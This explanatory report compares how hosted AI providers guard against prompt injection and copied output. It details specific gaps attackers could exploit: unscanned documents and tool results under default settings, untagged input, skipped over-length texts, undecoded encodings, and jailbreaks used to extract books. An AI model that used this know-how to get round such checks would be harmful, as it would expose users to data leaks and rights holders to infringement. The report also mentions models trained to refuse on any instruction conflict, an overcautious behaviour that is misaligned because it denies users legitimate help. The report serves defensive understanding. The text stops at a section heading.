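# Prompt-Injection and Copyright Safeguards in Hosted AI Services: What They Cover and What They Miss

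## The two risks and where the safeguards sit

A hosted AI service is an AI model that runs on the provider's computers and that customers reach through an app or a programming interface. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all run such services. Providers say they defend against two risks. The first is prompt injection, in which someone gets their own instructions into the text a model works from, and the model follows those instead of its developer's or user's. The second is copying, in which the model reproduces a passage from a book, article, song or program in its training data closely enough to infringe copyright.

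Prompt injection and copying have little in common technically. Prompt injection enters through the text of a request, while copying draws on training material the model has retained. Providers place safeguards against both in the software around the model.

### One request, start to finish

A bare language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Software selects one token according to a rule, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities from the selection rule. Training fixes the probabilities by setting the model's weights, the numbers inside it. The selection rule often involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Anyone who downloads an open model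 such as Meta's Llama has the weights and can choose the rule, but ChatGPT and Claude users have neither the weights nor that choice. They use a product that combines the model with other components, including user interfaces, programming interfaces and filters, as *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains.

Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture company asks an assistant to summarise the week's emails from suppliers. The developer has already written a system prompt, which Microsoft also calls a metaprompt. It contains standing instructions telling the model to help only with purchasing. The service puts the system prompt first and the manager's message after it, then fetches the emails. Microsoft describes the service as joining this outside text to the user's instruction and giving the model the combination. An input filter, a separate classifier, checks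 incoming material and can flag or block it.

The model may answer directly or call a tool, such as a search of the order database. The tool's result goes into the same text, and the model continues from there. An output filter checks the finished answer, and whatever passes goes to the manager.

Few products check all of this path. Microsoft offers four checkpoints in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checkpoints exist only for agents (models that take actions through tools), and Microsoft still labels them a preview. For a model used without an agent, developers also choose what happens when a filter flags text: it can block the text or just attach a note and let it through. On Amazon's cloud platform, developers can have the filter evaluate only the user's part of the input and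 skip search results and conversation history, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. With that setting, the suppliers' emails would go to the model unchecked.

### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection arises because all the parts of a request reach the model as one stretch of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with an older one in databases. A programmer can mark a visitor's text as data, and the database engine will then never run it as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the ones before, regardless of who wrote them.

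In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the developer. For example, a customer might get a shop's chatbot, which was set up for orders and returns, to write a birthday poem. The shop pays for the poem, and nobody else loses anything.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that a model will read on behalf of a user who has done nothing unusual. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The candidate never touches the system, and the recruiter, who only asked for a score, gets a false one. The potential harm grows with the model's access. Microsoft lists two main kinds of harm, leaks of the user's data and actions the user never intended, but adds that many injections have no security impact.

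A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the model break the safety rules its provider trained into it. A mild example is getting a polite chatbot to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. The same trick can also be a direct injection if the developer's system prompt forbids swearing. The two differ in whose rules the user is trying to get around, the provider's or the developer's.

Providers don't use these names consistently. Microsoft groups direct injection and jailbreaks as "user prompt attacks", a feature it used to call jailbreak risk detection, and calls indirect injection "document attacks". Another Microsoft page calls direct attacks "jailbreak" and gives several names for indirect ones, including "cross-domain prompt injection". Amazon has a single category, "Prompt Attack". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third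 party, so the birthday poem would not count. These differences matter when comparing products, because a filter's good record against "prompt attacks" may come entirely from catching users' jailbreaks, which would be little evidence that it can catch a poisoned email.

### How a model comes to copy

For most prompts, a model spreads its probability over many plausible continuations. But some training texts affect the weights so strongly that one continuation dominates. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95 per cent of the time. Researchers extracted effectively the whole first Harry Potter novel from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using a rule that always selects the most likely next token.

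Memorisation is the storage of particular training text in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann give lawyers a stricter definition, under which a model has memorised a piece of training data when one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction is getting the model to output memorised text, word for word or nearly. Regurgitation is any output that reproduces training text, whether or not anyone sought it.

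The *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft shows why people argue over the last two. The newspaper's complaint, filed in December 2023, showed GPT-4 producing hundreds of words of its articles with small variations. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had either told the model to regurgitate the articles or picked its examples from many attempts, and that ordinary users don't behave that way. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that prompts can bring out memorised text because training put it in the model. They have the stronger argument about the mechanism, but OpenAI's point still bears on how often an ordinary customer will meet a copy by accident.

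An output without copied text is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised any. Lemley and Cooper point out that a hosted system may withhold a passage its model has memorised. An output filter therefore reduces regurgitation without changing what the model has memorised.

Copied output can infringe even where training was lawful, because copyright law looks at each act of copying separately. In the United States, much depends on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying and that courts apply use by use. In a case that three authors brought against Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies of books in a permanent library was not. The court did not rule on output, since the authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave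 users an infringing copy. It wrote that they "would have a different case" if Claude had done so.

In a *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying 499 works, both in training Claude and in Claude's outputs. Lemley and Cooper report that a Munich court held in November 2025 that song lyrics in ChatGPT's output infringed copyright. A copy doesn't have to be perfect to infringe, since substantial similarity is enough under US law. German and British courts have split on whether a model's weights themselves count as a copy, but an output can infringe either way.

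### Four layers of safeguard

A provider can act at four places, and each has a version for both risks.

Model training comes first. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and to ignore injections. Against copying, a provider can change what it trains on and how, which Cooper and Grimmelmann say may be anywhere from trivially easy to impractically hard. Filters are the second layer. On the way in they look for attacks, and on the way out they look for known text, for instance by comparing the answer with a database of protected works. (Such a filter may need copies of its own. The court in the Anthropic case noted that neither side had raised the question.)

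Product design covers the developer's decisions about the system around the model: the wording of the system prompt, how the service marks outside text, which files and tools the model can reach, and when a person has to approve an action. The last layer is contract, which includes terms of use and indemnities. Terms of use forbid certain behaviour, and OpenAI relied on them when it told the *Times* that the newspaper's prompting was not "allowed user activity". An indemnity is a provider's promise to defend a customer against a legal claim and pay the resulting costs. Both settle who is to blame and who pays, but neither changes what the model outputs.

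Security engineers care more about whether a defence is probabilistic or deterministic than about which of these layers it belongs to. A probabilistic defence only makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic defence is a design rule that blocks a given outcome whatever the model outputs. Training, attack-detecting classifiers and careful system prompts are all probabilistic. Microsoft gives an example of a deterministic defence. After an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, showed that injected instructions could leak a user's data through an image link, Microsoft blocked that route altogether, so data could no longer leak through that route even if the model followed the injected instructions.

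OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some callers will lie, and a few of the lies will work, so the company caps refunds in software that the worker cannot override. David C, writing from the government side, also advises designers to focus on such limits more than on keeping malicious text out.

A deterministic safeguard reliably blocks only the specific action it covers. A cap on refunds does not prevent rude replies, and blocking image links does not stop an attacker from slanting a summary. Microsoft concedes that nobody yet knows how to detect indirect injection deterministically, so providers rely on probabilistic detection. Copyright safeguards have a similar limit. Software can reliably block exact matches to listed texts, but infringement extends to near matches and to works that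 are not listed. User approval falls between deterministic and probabilistic safeguards, because an email cannot go out without a click, but the user may not check it carefully before clicking.

### Why one filter package covers both

The most obvious reason to study these risks together is that customers often buy the protections together. Microsoft's content-safety service includes both Prompt Shields, which detects attacks, and a detector for protected text such as lyrics, articles and recipes. Foundry lets a developer turn on both in a single named guardrail. Other companies offer both protections to their own customers. In its *May 2026* (2026) release notes, UiPath, which sells automation software, announced a check for user prompt attacks and an "IP protection" check on generated text and code. The IP check runs on Microsoft's service. Not every provider lists both, however. Amazon's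 guardrails page describes six types of safeguard, one of which covers prompt attacks, but has no entry for copied text.

The two risks are also connected because a jailbreak can expose copied text, so a weak defence against jailbreaks also weakens the copyright safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) had to jailbreak two hosted models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, before trying to extract long passages of books. Microsoft's lawyers appear to have seen the link as well, since the company makes its copyright cover conditional on the use of its jailbreak filter.

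### What each kind of evidence can show

Provider documents are the best source for what a safeguard is meant to do, where in the path it runs and what the customer has to switch on, but they are a poor source for how well it works. Unlike testing, theory can show that a certain guarantee is impossible, or possible only under stated conditions, but it gives no failure rates for an actual product.

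To measure how well a filter works, researchers run a fixed set of prompts through it and report its detection rate, the share of real attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that flags everything catches every attack. A larger weakness is that the test prompts don't change, whereas David C warns that attackers can rephrase an attack without end. OpenAI says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence, is closer to what a determined opponent would do. Tests of this kind report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. That rate depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so a defence that withstands one group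 of attackers may still fail against others. Extraction experiments need the same caution, and Ahmed and colleagues decline to use theirs to rank services by overall risk.

An incident report shows that a failure can happen in a product people use, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the attacks that failed or went unnoticed. User reports have the same problem, and outsiders can rarely check them.

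Court records contain sworn evidence and documents that companies would not otherwise release, but a court decides only the questions the parties put before it. In its order in the authors' case, the court described Claude's filters as ensuring that no infringing output reached users. It cited the authors' own expert for the filters' existence, but nobody in the case disputed how well they worked, so the description is weak evidence of their performance. Output is in dispute in the music publishers' case, but the facts have been slow to emerge. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at one hearing the judge could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

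## What providers say their prompt-injection defences cover

Microsoft, Amazon and Google each offer a filter that checks text for prompt injection, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their models to resist it. The companies' manuals are especially good evidence of a filter's gaps, because a company has little reason to invent them. Most of the manuals are undated, and the companies revise them in place, so an undated claim can be relied on only for late 2026.

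A model receives a request as one stretch of text, so all of these defences depend on someone, usually the customer's developer, marking who wrote each part.

### Microsoft: Prompt Shields and Spotlighting

Prompt Shields has two checks. The check for user prompt attacks scans what the user typed. The check for document attacks scans third-party material, and can run on user input that includes documents or on what a tool returns to an agent. If a purchasing manager asks for a summary of supplier emails, the first check covers the request and the second covers the emails.

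Microsoft lists four kinds of user attack: telling the model to drop its rules, planting a made-up conversation inside a single message, giving the model a persona without limits, and using ciphers or other encodings to get round the rules. Its list of document attacks repeats these four and adds six more, defined by the attacker's goal: falsifying or pushing information, gaining access to systems, stealing or altering data, making the assistant unusable, fraud, and spreading malware. In Microsoft's example, a document contains an instruction for the assistant to announce a security breach on the company blog.

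Some of these classes are broad enough to flag harmless users. The persona class includes treating the system as if it had emotions or opinions, and one of the sample attacks is a user asking to chat only in URL encoding, the format that web addresses use for special characters. Microsoft's main suggestion for false positives is to switch the shield from blocking to annotating, so that the developer's own software handles flagged content. But Microsoft offers annotation alone only for models. Guardrails on agents must block, so developers can't use the easiest fix when an agent has too many false alarms. Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning, but then an attack sent from a trusted supplier's compromised email account would not be scanned.

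The default settings matter more than the list of classes. Microsoft includes the user prompt check in the default safety policies for its hosted OpenAI models, but not the document check. If a developer keeps the defaults, the service therefore checks the manager's message but not the suppliers' emails, which are the more likely source of an attack on the manager.

Switching on the document check may not be enough either. In the older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft tells developers to wrap each document in a marker so that the filter can find it. According to the same guidance, the ordinary checks run on the user's latest message, which would make it harder to spot an attack built up over several messages.

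Developers can also lose coverage when they use agents. An agent inherits its model's guardrail until the developer assigns it one of its own, which completely replaces the model's. If the agent's guardrail has no control for tool responses, nothing scans the text that tools return, even if the model's guardrail has that control. Agents built outside Foundry's agent service do not get these checks.

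In a July 2025 blog post, Microsoft called its Prompt Shields classifier a probabilistic defence and said that it trains the classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Training on known techniques suggests that the classifier will miss some attacks with unfamiliar wording, though only tests can show how many.

Spotlighting, which Microsoft also developed, does not look for attacks. It changes the appearance of outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's and user's instructions. The July 2025 post describes three modes:

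- **Delimiting** puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout the text, for instance between every two words.
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole text in a well-known code such as base-64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that the model can still decode.

In every mode, the system prompt also instructs the model not to follow commands in the marked text. The marking makes a command hidden in a supplier's email look different from anything the manager or developer wrote. Spotlighting works only if the model follows the system prompt, so it too is probabilistic.

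The hosted version of Spotlighting uses base-64 and is a preview that is off by default. Encoding makes documents longer, which increases the cost and can push a large file over the model's input limit, and the model's replies sometimes mention the encoding unprompted. Spotlighting works only through the Chat Completions API. By Microsoft's own technical description, it does not detect anything, and Foundry does not apply it to agents. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement of the preview, which said Spotlighting helps developers detect malicious instructions "before they reach an agent". Developers who want it for an agent could still build one of its modes into their own software, since Microsoft has published how they work.

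### Amazon: a filter for user prompts

Amazon's filter is part of Bedrock Guardrails, the safety service of its AI platform. In *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS defines prompt attacks as "user prompts" of three kinds: jailbreaks, prompt injections, and prompt leakage (attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt or other confidential instructions). Its example of an injection is a bank customer who tells the bank's assistant to become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. This is direct injection, and the definition does not cover instructions that a third party hides in a document.

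Elsewhere, though, AWS advises developers to run the same filter over everything an agent retrieves, and calls retrieved content "the most commonly missed surface". The advice is sensible, but AWS defines the filter in terms of hostile users, and it may do worse on a poisoned web page, where the attacker can phrase an instruction as ordinary business prose. AWS gives no figures for how well the filter works on retrieved content.

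The filter also needs help distinguishing the developer's text from the user's. A developer might write that the model is a polite banking assistant, and an attacker might write that it is a chemistry expert. Because the two sentences have the same form, a classifier that reads both could easily flag the developer's. To prevent this, AWS lets developers put a pair of markers, called input tags, around the user's text so that the filter checks only the text between them.

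On two of Bedrock's interfaces, InvokeModel and its streaming version, the prompt-attack filter runs only if the developer tags the user input. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that when a prompt has no tags, the guardrail applies every filter except prompt-attack detection to the whole prompt. A developer who forgets the tags may not notice, because the guardrail can still block hateful messages. AWS also recommends a new random tag for every request, because a user who could predict the tag might close it early and place text outside the checked portion.

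Another interface, Converse, checks the text of messages without requiring tags. However, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail does not evaluate tool results, tool descriptions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool. A web page that an agent fetches through a tool therefore reaches the model unchecked unless the developer arranges a separate check.

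AWS's security blog post *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* acknowledges that outside data can influence an agent before the guardrail can evaluate it. The post also says that "Guardrails cover what the model sees", but this overstates their coverage because the model sees tool results, which the Converse API does not check.

To address this, the post provides sample code that calls the guardrail at three more points: before the model runs, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns. The code appears to leave a gap, because it submits tool results under the guardrail's rules for output, while the prompt-attack settings in AWS's manual apply to input. A developer who copied the code would probably screen a fetched page for hate speech and personal data but not for injection.

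The filter assigns each text a level of confidence that it is an attack, and the customer chooses a strength setting that determines which levels to block. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four settings. "None" turns blocking off, "Low" blocks only text classified as an attack with high confidence, "Medium" adds medium confidence, and "High" adds low confidence. Customers can also have the filter report detections without acting on them, as they can with Microsoft's shield.

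The filter also has two tiers. The older one, Classic, supports English, French and Spanish and cannot detect prompt leakage. AWS launched the other, Standard, in June 2025. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes Standard as more robust against prompt attacks but gives no figure for the improvement. It also describes Standard as supporting many more languages and detecting harmful content inside code, such as in comments and variable names. Customers have to move existing Classic guardrails to Standard themselves, and Standard may send text to data centres in other regions for checking, which some companies' privacy rules forbid.

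AWS filled some of the gaps around tools with an API it announced on 16 June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). Developers can call it at any step of an agent's work, including just after a tool returns a result, and can check for jailbreaks, injection and leakage separately. The API returns scores between 0 and 1 but does not block anything, so developers must write the code that acts on the scores.

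The next day's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), concerned AWS's platform for running agents, where customers can apply the guardrail at a gateway between an agent and its tools. The gateway sits outside the agent's code, so an agent under an attacker's control cannot simply skip the check. But the gateway can only inspect traffic that passes through it.

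AWS's *Prompt injection security* says that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer", just as customers must protect their own databases against SQL injection, an older attack that David C contrasts with prompt injection. Some of AWS's advice comes from its comparison with SQL injection, such as removing special characters from input and using parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. This advice works poorly for a language model, which has no way to keep the two apart. AWS's advice to give the application as little access as possible is more useful, because it limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

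### Google: Model Armor and its stated limits

Google's filter, Model Armor, can screen prompts and responses for models on Google's cloud or any other. It uses a single detector for prompt injection and jailbreaks, and it can scan the text of PDFs, Word files, spreadsheets and slides. It has no separate category for attacks by third parties, so customers cannot tell from an alert's category whether a user or a document caused it.

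Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists three thresholds. "High" flags only content that is almost certainly an attack, "medium and above" flags more, and "low and above" flags anything with even a slight sign of an attack. At Amazon, "high" is the strictest setting, so a developer who moved to Google and kept the filter on "high" would be using Google's most lenient setting.

Google says the most sensitive setting may suit cases where a missed attack would be very damaging, but it recommends starting at the less sensitive medium or high setting to limit false positives. For applications like Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, it recommends high, the least sensitive of the three. Google is therefore advising customers to accept more missed attacks in exchange for fewer interruptions to legitimate work, even though a workplace assistant reads many documents written by outsiders.

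Model Armor can respond to a detection in two ways. "Inspect only" logs the detection and lets the text continue, which is useless unless the customer has turned on Google's logging service. "Inspect and block" logs the detection and returns a verdict, but the software that called Model Armor has to do the blocking. Google advises customers to start with "Inspect only" and switch to "Inspect and block" after studying the logs.

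Google is the most forthcoming of the three about what its filter cannot read. Model Armor judges each prompt and response alone and keeps no history of the conversation, so an attacker could spread an instruction over several messages that each look innocent. It does not decode encoded text, including base-64, whereas Microsoft lists encoding attacks among the classes its own shield recognises. (A developer who copied Spotlighting's encoding mode would need to run Model Armor before encoding the documents, or it would have nothing legible to scan.)

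Model Armor does not cover audio or video. It accepts images in three file formats, up to 4 MB each, and only in two of Google's broad regions, the US and the EU. It does not scan images inside files, so it would miss an instruction in a picture in a PDF. The two standard methods for checking prompts and responses accept one image at a time and skip images sent with text.

Google Cloud's Model Armor also limits the length of text its injection filter screens. The current manual lists a limit of 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, while an older version listed 10,000 tokens. If a text exceeds the limit and the filter finds no attack, it returns "skipped" instead of "no match". A program that stops a request only on a positive match will therefore let the text through. Model Armor does not scan files over 4 MB. One streaming mode, which checks text as it arrives, has no token limit.

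### Training models to rank instructions

Filters stand outside the model. The alternative is to train the model itself to give some instructions more weight than others, according to where they come from. In OpenAI's ranking, system messages come first, then the developer, then the user, and then text from tools. (OpenAI uses "system" here for top-level safety policies and "developer" for a product's own instructions, which are what most companies call the system prompt.)

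The AI news site The Decoder reports that the 2024 version of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy had only three levels and used language models to judge whether a trained model had obeyed the right instruction. In March 2026 OpenAI published a successor, which *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents as a way to make models follow the most trusted source more reliably.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to train a model to rank conflicting instructions correctly. A model that breaks a developer's rule may have ranked the instructions wrongly, or it may have failed to carry out a difficult instruction, and the trainer can't easily tell which. Some conflicts are also subtle. A model can also learn to refuse whenever it detects a conflict, which avoids breaking rules but makes the model unhelpful.

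OpenAI created a set of training tasks that simple programs can grade, because language-model judges are error-prone. The model earns a reward for following the right instruction, while the training process keeps generating new attacks against it.

After this training, the small model GPT-5-Mini ranked instructions correctly 94.1 per cent of the time on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1 per cent, but it still failed about one time in seventeen. Its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. It also achieved the maximum score on an internal OpenAI test of injections against agents, but Guo and colleagues describe that test as static.

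Outside researchers are less sure that the ranking holds inside the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says that a strong system prompt should in principle defeat most injections, but reports that models can still give too much internal weight to a lower-ranked request.

Even a perfectly trained ranking would not be enough, because a ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, and many injections don't create one. Suppose a supplier's email tells the assistant to mark that supplier as preferred. The developer's only instruction was to help with purchasing, and the manager has asked for a summary, so nothing ranked above the email forbids the request. To resist it, the model also has to learn that text from a tool is material to work on and has no authority of its own.

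Anthropic's published constitution for Claude (January 2026) says Claude should treat instructions inside documents, emails and search results as information, and take its directions from Anthropic, the developer and the user. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025), Anthropic describes training Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewarding it for refusing to comply. Anthropic also runs classifiers over untrusted content that enters the model's context, but it says no browser agent is immune to prompt injection. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) says Google also trains Gemini on adversarial examples and uses classifiers to look for malicious instructions in emails and files.

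Customers do not have to switch this training on, but they can undermine it. If a developer's software pastes a supplier's email into the manager's message, the model may give the email the manager's rank. Like Amazon's tags and Microsoft's document markers, trained ranking depends on correct labelling.

### Coverage, defaults and admitted limits

| Defence | What it scans | On by default? | What the customer must do | Limits the provider admits |
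|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Prompt Shields | User messages, documents and, for agents, tool results | User check yes; document check not listed among the defaults | Turn on the document check, mark documents (older portal), add a control for tool results | Probabilistic; tool scanning is a preview; agents cannot use annotation alone |
| Microsoft: Spotlighting | Nothing; it re-encodes outside documents | No | Turn it on | Preview; not for agents; longer inputs; stray remarks about encoding |
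| AWS: Bedrock prompt-attack filter | Tagged user text or, through Converse, message text | No | Create a guardrail, choose strength and tier, tag user text on InvokeModel | Converse skips tool results and tool calls; only the Standard tier detects leakage |
| Google Cloud: Model Armor | Prompts, responses, text in common file types, some images | No | Enable injection detection, set a threshold, choose blocking, handle "skipped" results | Judges each turn alone; does not decode text; 65,536-token limit; many images excluded |
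| OpenAI: instruction-ranking training | Nothing; it changes how the model weighs instructions | Yes, as part of the model | Label each piece of text with its true source | Some failures remain after training |

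## What providers say their copyright filters cover

Copied passages are easier to detect than prompt injections in one respect, because software can look up the original. Microsoft, GitHub and Google all document checks for copied output. Microsoft publishes limits in words and characters, GitHub gives one approximate length, and Google gives no length.

### How a matching filter works

The provider first builds an index of known works. When the model produces an answer, the filter searches the index for matching runs of text. If a match is long enough, the filter flags or blocks the answer, or adds a citation. The filter can detect copying only from works in its index, and the minimum match length determines how much copying it lets through. A low minimum catches short quotations but also flags stock phrases that nobody owns.

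GitHub tried such a filter in 2021, when one of its engineers looked for copied code in an internal trial of Copilot, its coding assistant. Nearly 300 employees had used Copilot in their daily work, and the engineer examined 453,780 of its Python suggestions. The filter counted brackets and punctuation marks as "words", ignored spaces and line breaks, and flagged any suggestion that shared a sequence of at least 60 words with Copilot's training code. (An average line of code has about ten.) Code the developer had already typed counted towards the 60, so a short suggestion could be flagged if it completed a well-known snippet.

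The filter flagged 473 suggestions. The engineer then removed near-repeats, repetitive text, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. That left 41 real recitations, about one for every ten weeks an employee used Copilot. GitHub estimated that only about 17 per cent of the filter's finds, counting repeats, were real recitations. The false positive rate still works out at less than one in a thousand because the filter passed nearly everything, so a matching filter can have a low false positive rate even when most of its flags are wrong.

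Copilot mostly recited code that many people had already copied. All 41 recited passages appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared more than a hundred times. Copilot also tended to recite near the start of a file, when it had little of the developer's own code to work from. In one case it began an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

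### Microsoft's rules for text

Microsoft calls its filter protected material detection. It released a preview in November 2023 and the full version in September 2024. Shao (2024), in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, describes the text check as a scan of the model's output for matches against an index of other people's text. The check has four categories, and Microsoft sets different limits for each:

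| Category | What Microsoft flags | What Microsoft allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | More than 11 words, or any substantial part of a song's words, chords or tabs | Shorter excerpts that are relevant to the user's query |
| News | More than 200 characters, copied exactly or substantially similar | Headlines, short relevant excerpts, brief factual summaries labelled as summaries |
| Selected web content | More than 200 characters, copied exactly or substantially similar | Shorter excerpts that are relevant to the user's query |
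| Recipes | 40 characters or more of matching anecdotes, creative names or creative descriptions | Lists of ingredients and basic cooking instructions |

Microsoft defines "selected web content" as pages on one domain, webmd.com, a health information site. The recipe limits follow copyright law, which gives little or no protection to a list of ingredients but does protect a personal story published with the recipe. Microsoft also exempts songs and news articles whose copyright has expired. In all four categories, it flags advice on getting around a paywall, even if the output contains no copied text.

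Microsoft's filter has no category for books. A recipe from a cookbook could match under the recipe rules, but Microsoft lists no rule for novels, biographies or textbooks. This is easy to miss because Microsoft's own examples include a marketing agency using the filter to catch excerpts from books and an e-learning company using it to screen for textbook material. The omission matters because, as Heise's *Autocomplete* reports, researchers could extract large parts of the first Harry Potter novel from several hosted models.

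According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, owners of text can ask Microsoft to protect it. A publisher might get a novel into the index this way, but Microsoft does not say whether it accepts whole books. Its documentation also does not list the works it has indexed, so customers can't check whether the filter covers a particular title.

According to Microsoft, the text check still covered only English in mid-2026, so a model could output the full lyrics of a Spanish-language song without breaching any limit Microsoft says it enforces.

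The exact word and character limits are probably the standard Microsoft wants the filter to meet, rather than a description of how it works. Microsoft describes the filter as a binary classifier, a model that sorts text into two groups, and a simple count of words and characters could not decide whether two passages are "substantially similar". Microsoft gives no detection rate alongside the limits, so customers can't tell how often the filter meets that standard.

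When the text check finds a match, it returns only "true", without naming the work or marking the copied passage. Shao overstates this result by writing that "true" means the filter has identified the content as a copyright violation. A match does not show whether the customer has a licence or whether a court would excuse the quotation as fair use. Microsoft also overstates a clean result when it writes in its manual that the filter ensures a writing platform's output is original. The filter has only four categories, one of them a single website, so it cannot ensure originality.

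### Microsoft's check for code

The code check compares output with code in GitHub repositories, where programmers store their projects. Microsoft warns that the filter will not detect code added to GitHub after 6 April 2023, when its index ends. By December 2026 the index was more than three and a half years out of date. Any Microsoft-hosted model trained on newer code may have memorised passages that the filter cannot match, and the gap grows with each new generation of models.

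GitHub's 2021 trial is somewhat reassuring, because if models mainly reproduce code that has spread through many projects, much of that code will be old enough to be in the index. But the trial covered an early model and one programming language, so it is weak evidence about current models.

It is also slightly unclear which index Microsoft's customers are using. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes the code filter in Foundry as "powered by GitHub Copilot", and GitHub refreshes Copilot's index every few months. But Microsoft gives its warning about 2023 for the Content Safety service, which also supplies the classifiers behind Foundry's guardrails. The 2023 date therefore probably applies in Foundry too, and customers would be wise to assume it does.

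Developers get more information about a match in code than about a match in text. In annotation mode, Microsoft returns an example of a public repository that contains the code, and it can include the licence. The developer can then credit the original programmer or remove the code. This option isn't available for agents, because their guardrails must block matches. An agent with its own guardrail has the copyright checks only if the developer includes them.

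Microsoft turns on both checks by default for the output of its hosted OpenAI models. Customers can turn them off, but they may then lose Microsoft's copyright indemnity.

Even with both checks on, copied material can get through in two ways. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the service sends the answer unfiltered, with an error message that the customer's software has to look for. Copied material can also get through during streaming, when users see the answer as the model writes it. The service releases each completed segment and stops only when it detects a problem, so the opening of a copied article may already be on the screen by then.

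### Four outputs under Microsoft's rules

Suppose a magazine publisher's writing assistant runs on a model that Microsoft hosts, with both checks on and set to block. In one day the assistant produces four exact copies of protected material, and all the text in them is in English.

Microsoft's rules limit quotes from song lyrics to 11 words, so the service blocks an answer that quotes 12, if the song is in the index. Quoting 11 words would usually pass, but it could still break the rules if those words made up a substantial part of a very short song.

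A 150-character quotation from a news article is under the 200-character limit, but it must also be relevant to what the writer asked for and must not be a substantial part of the article. A quotation of that length might be most of a two-sentence news brief.

**A page of a novel.** None of Microsoft's categories covers this, so the page would not be flagged under its rules, even though a typical page has roughly 1,800 characters, nine times the limit for news. The filter might still catch the page if the publisher had arranged for Microsoft to index it, or if a newspaper had printed the same page as an extract.

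Code first published in 2025 passes the filter because the filter has no copy to compare it with. However, if the 2025 project copied the code from an older project, the filter could match the older version.

Under these rules, Microsoft's filter blocks the shortest of the publisher's assistant's four texts, twelve words of a song, and allows the longest, a page of a novel. The novelist's claim to that page is at least as strong as the songwriter's claim to those twelve words.

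### GitHub Copilot

After the 2021 trial, GitHub planned to build the duplicate search into Copilot so that users would know when it was quoting. GitHub now compares each suggestion and the code around it against an index of all public repositories on its site. GitHub says the comparison covers about 150 characters, or a few lines of code.

The developer or their employer chooses whether Copilot may suggest code that matches public code. If they don't allow it, Copilot discards the match, which prevents copying of the kind its search can detect. If they do, Copilot shows the code with the addresses of the files that contain it and the name of the licence, if it finds one. The developer then decides whether to credit the source or remove the code.

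In the second mode, GitHub logs a reference for a matching suggestion in the editor only when the developer accepts the suggestion. In the chat window, a notice of the match appears with the response. For Copilot's cloud agent, which can work on a task by itself, the notice appears in the session log, so a developer who reviews only the finished code could miss it.

GitHub does not check code that the developer wrote or suggestions that the developer has altered. It also leaves out private repositories and anything published outside GitHub, such as code in a textbook or on a company's own site. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so very recent code may be missing, along with code from projects deleted before the last refresh. These gaps are much smaller than Microsoft's, because a delay of a few months matters less than one of three and a half years.

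GitHub says that matches with public code typically occur in less than one per cent of Copilot's suggestions, but it gives no date or sample for the figure. Employees in the 2021 trial each received about 1,150 Python suggestions a week, so a rate just under one per cent would produce about eleven matches a week for each of them. The true rate could be far lower, and many of the matches would be routine code that any programmer might write. A match also doesn't prove that Copilot memorised anything, because GitHub searches all public code and some short passages will coincide by chance.

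### Google's recitation stop

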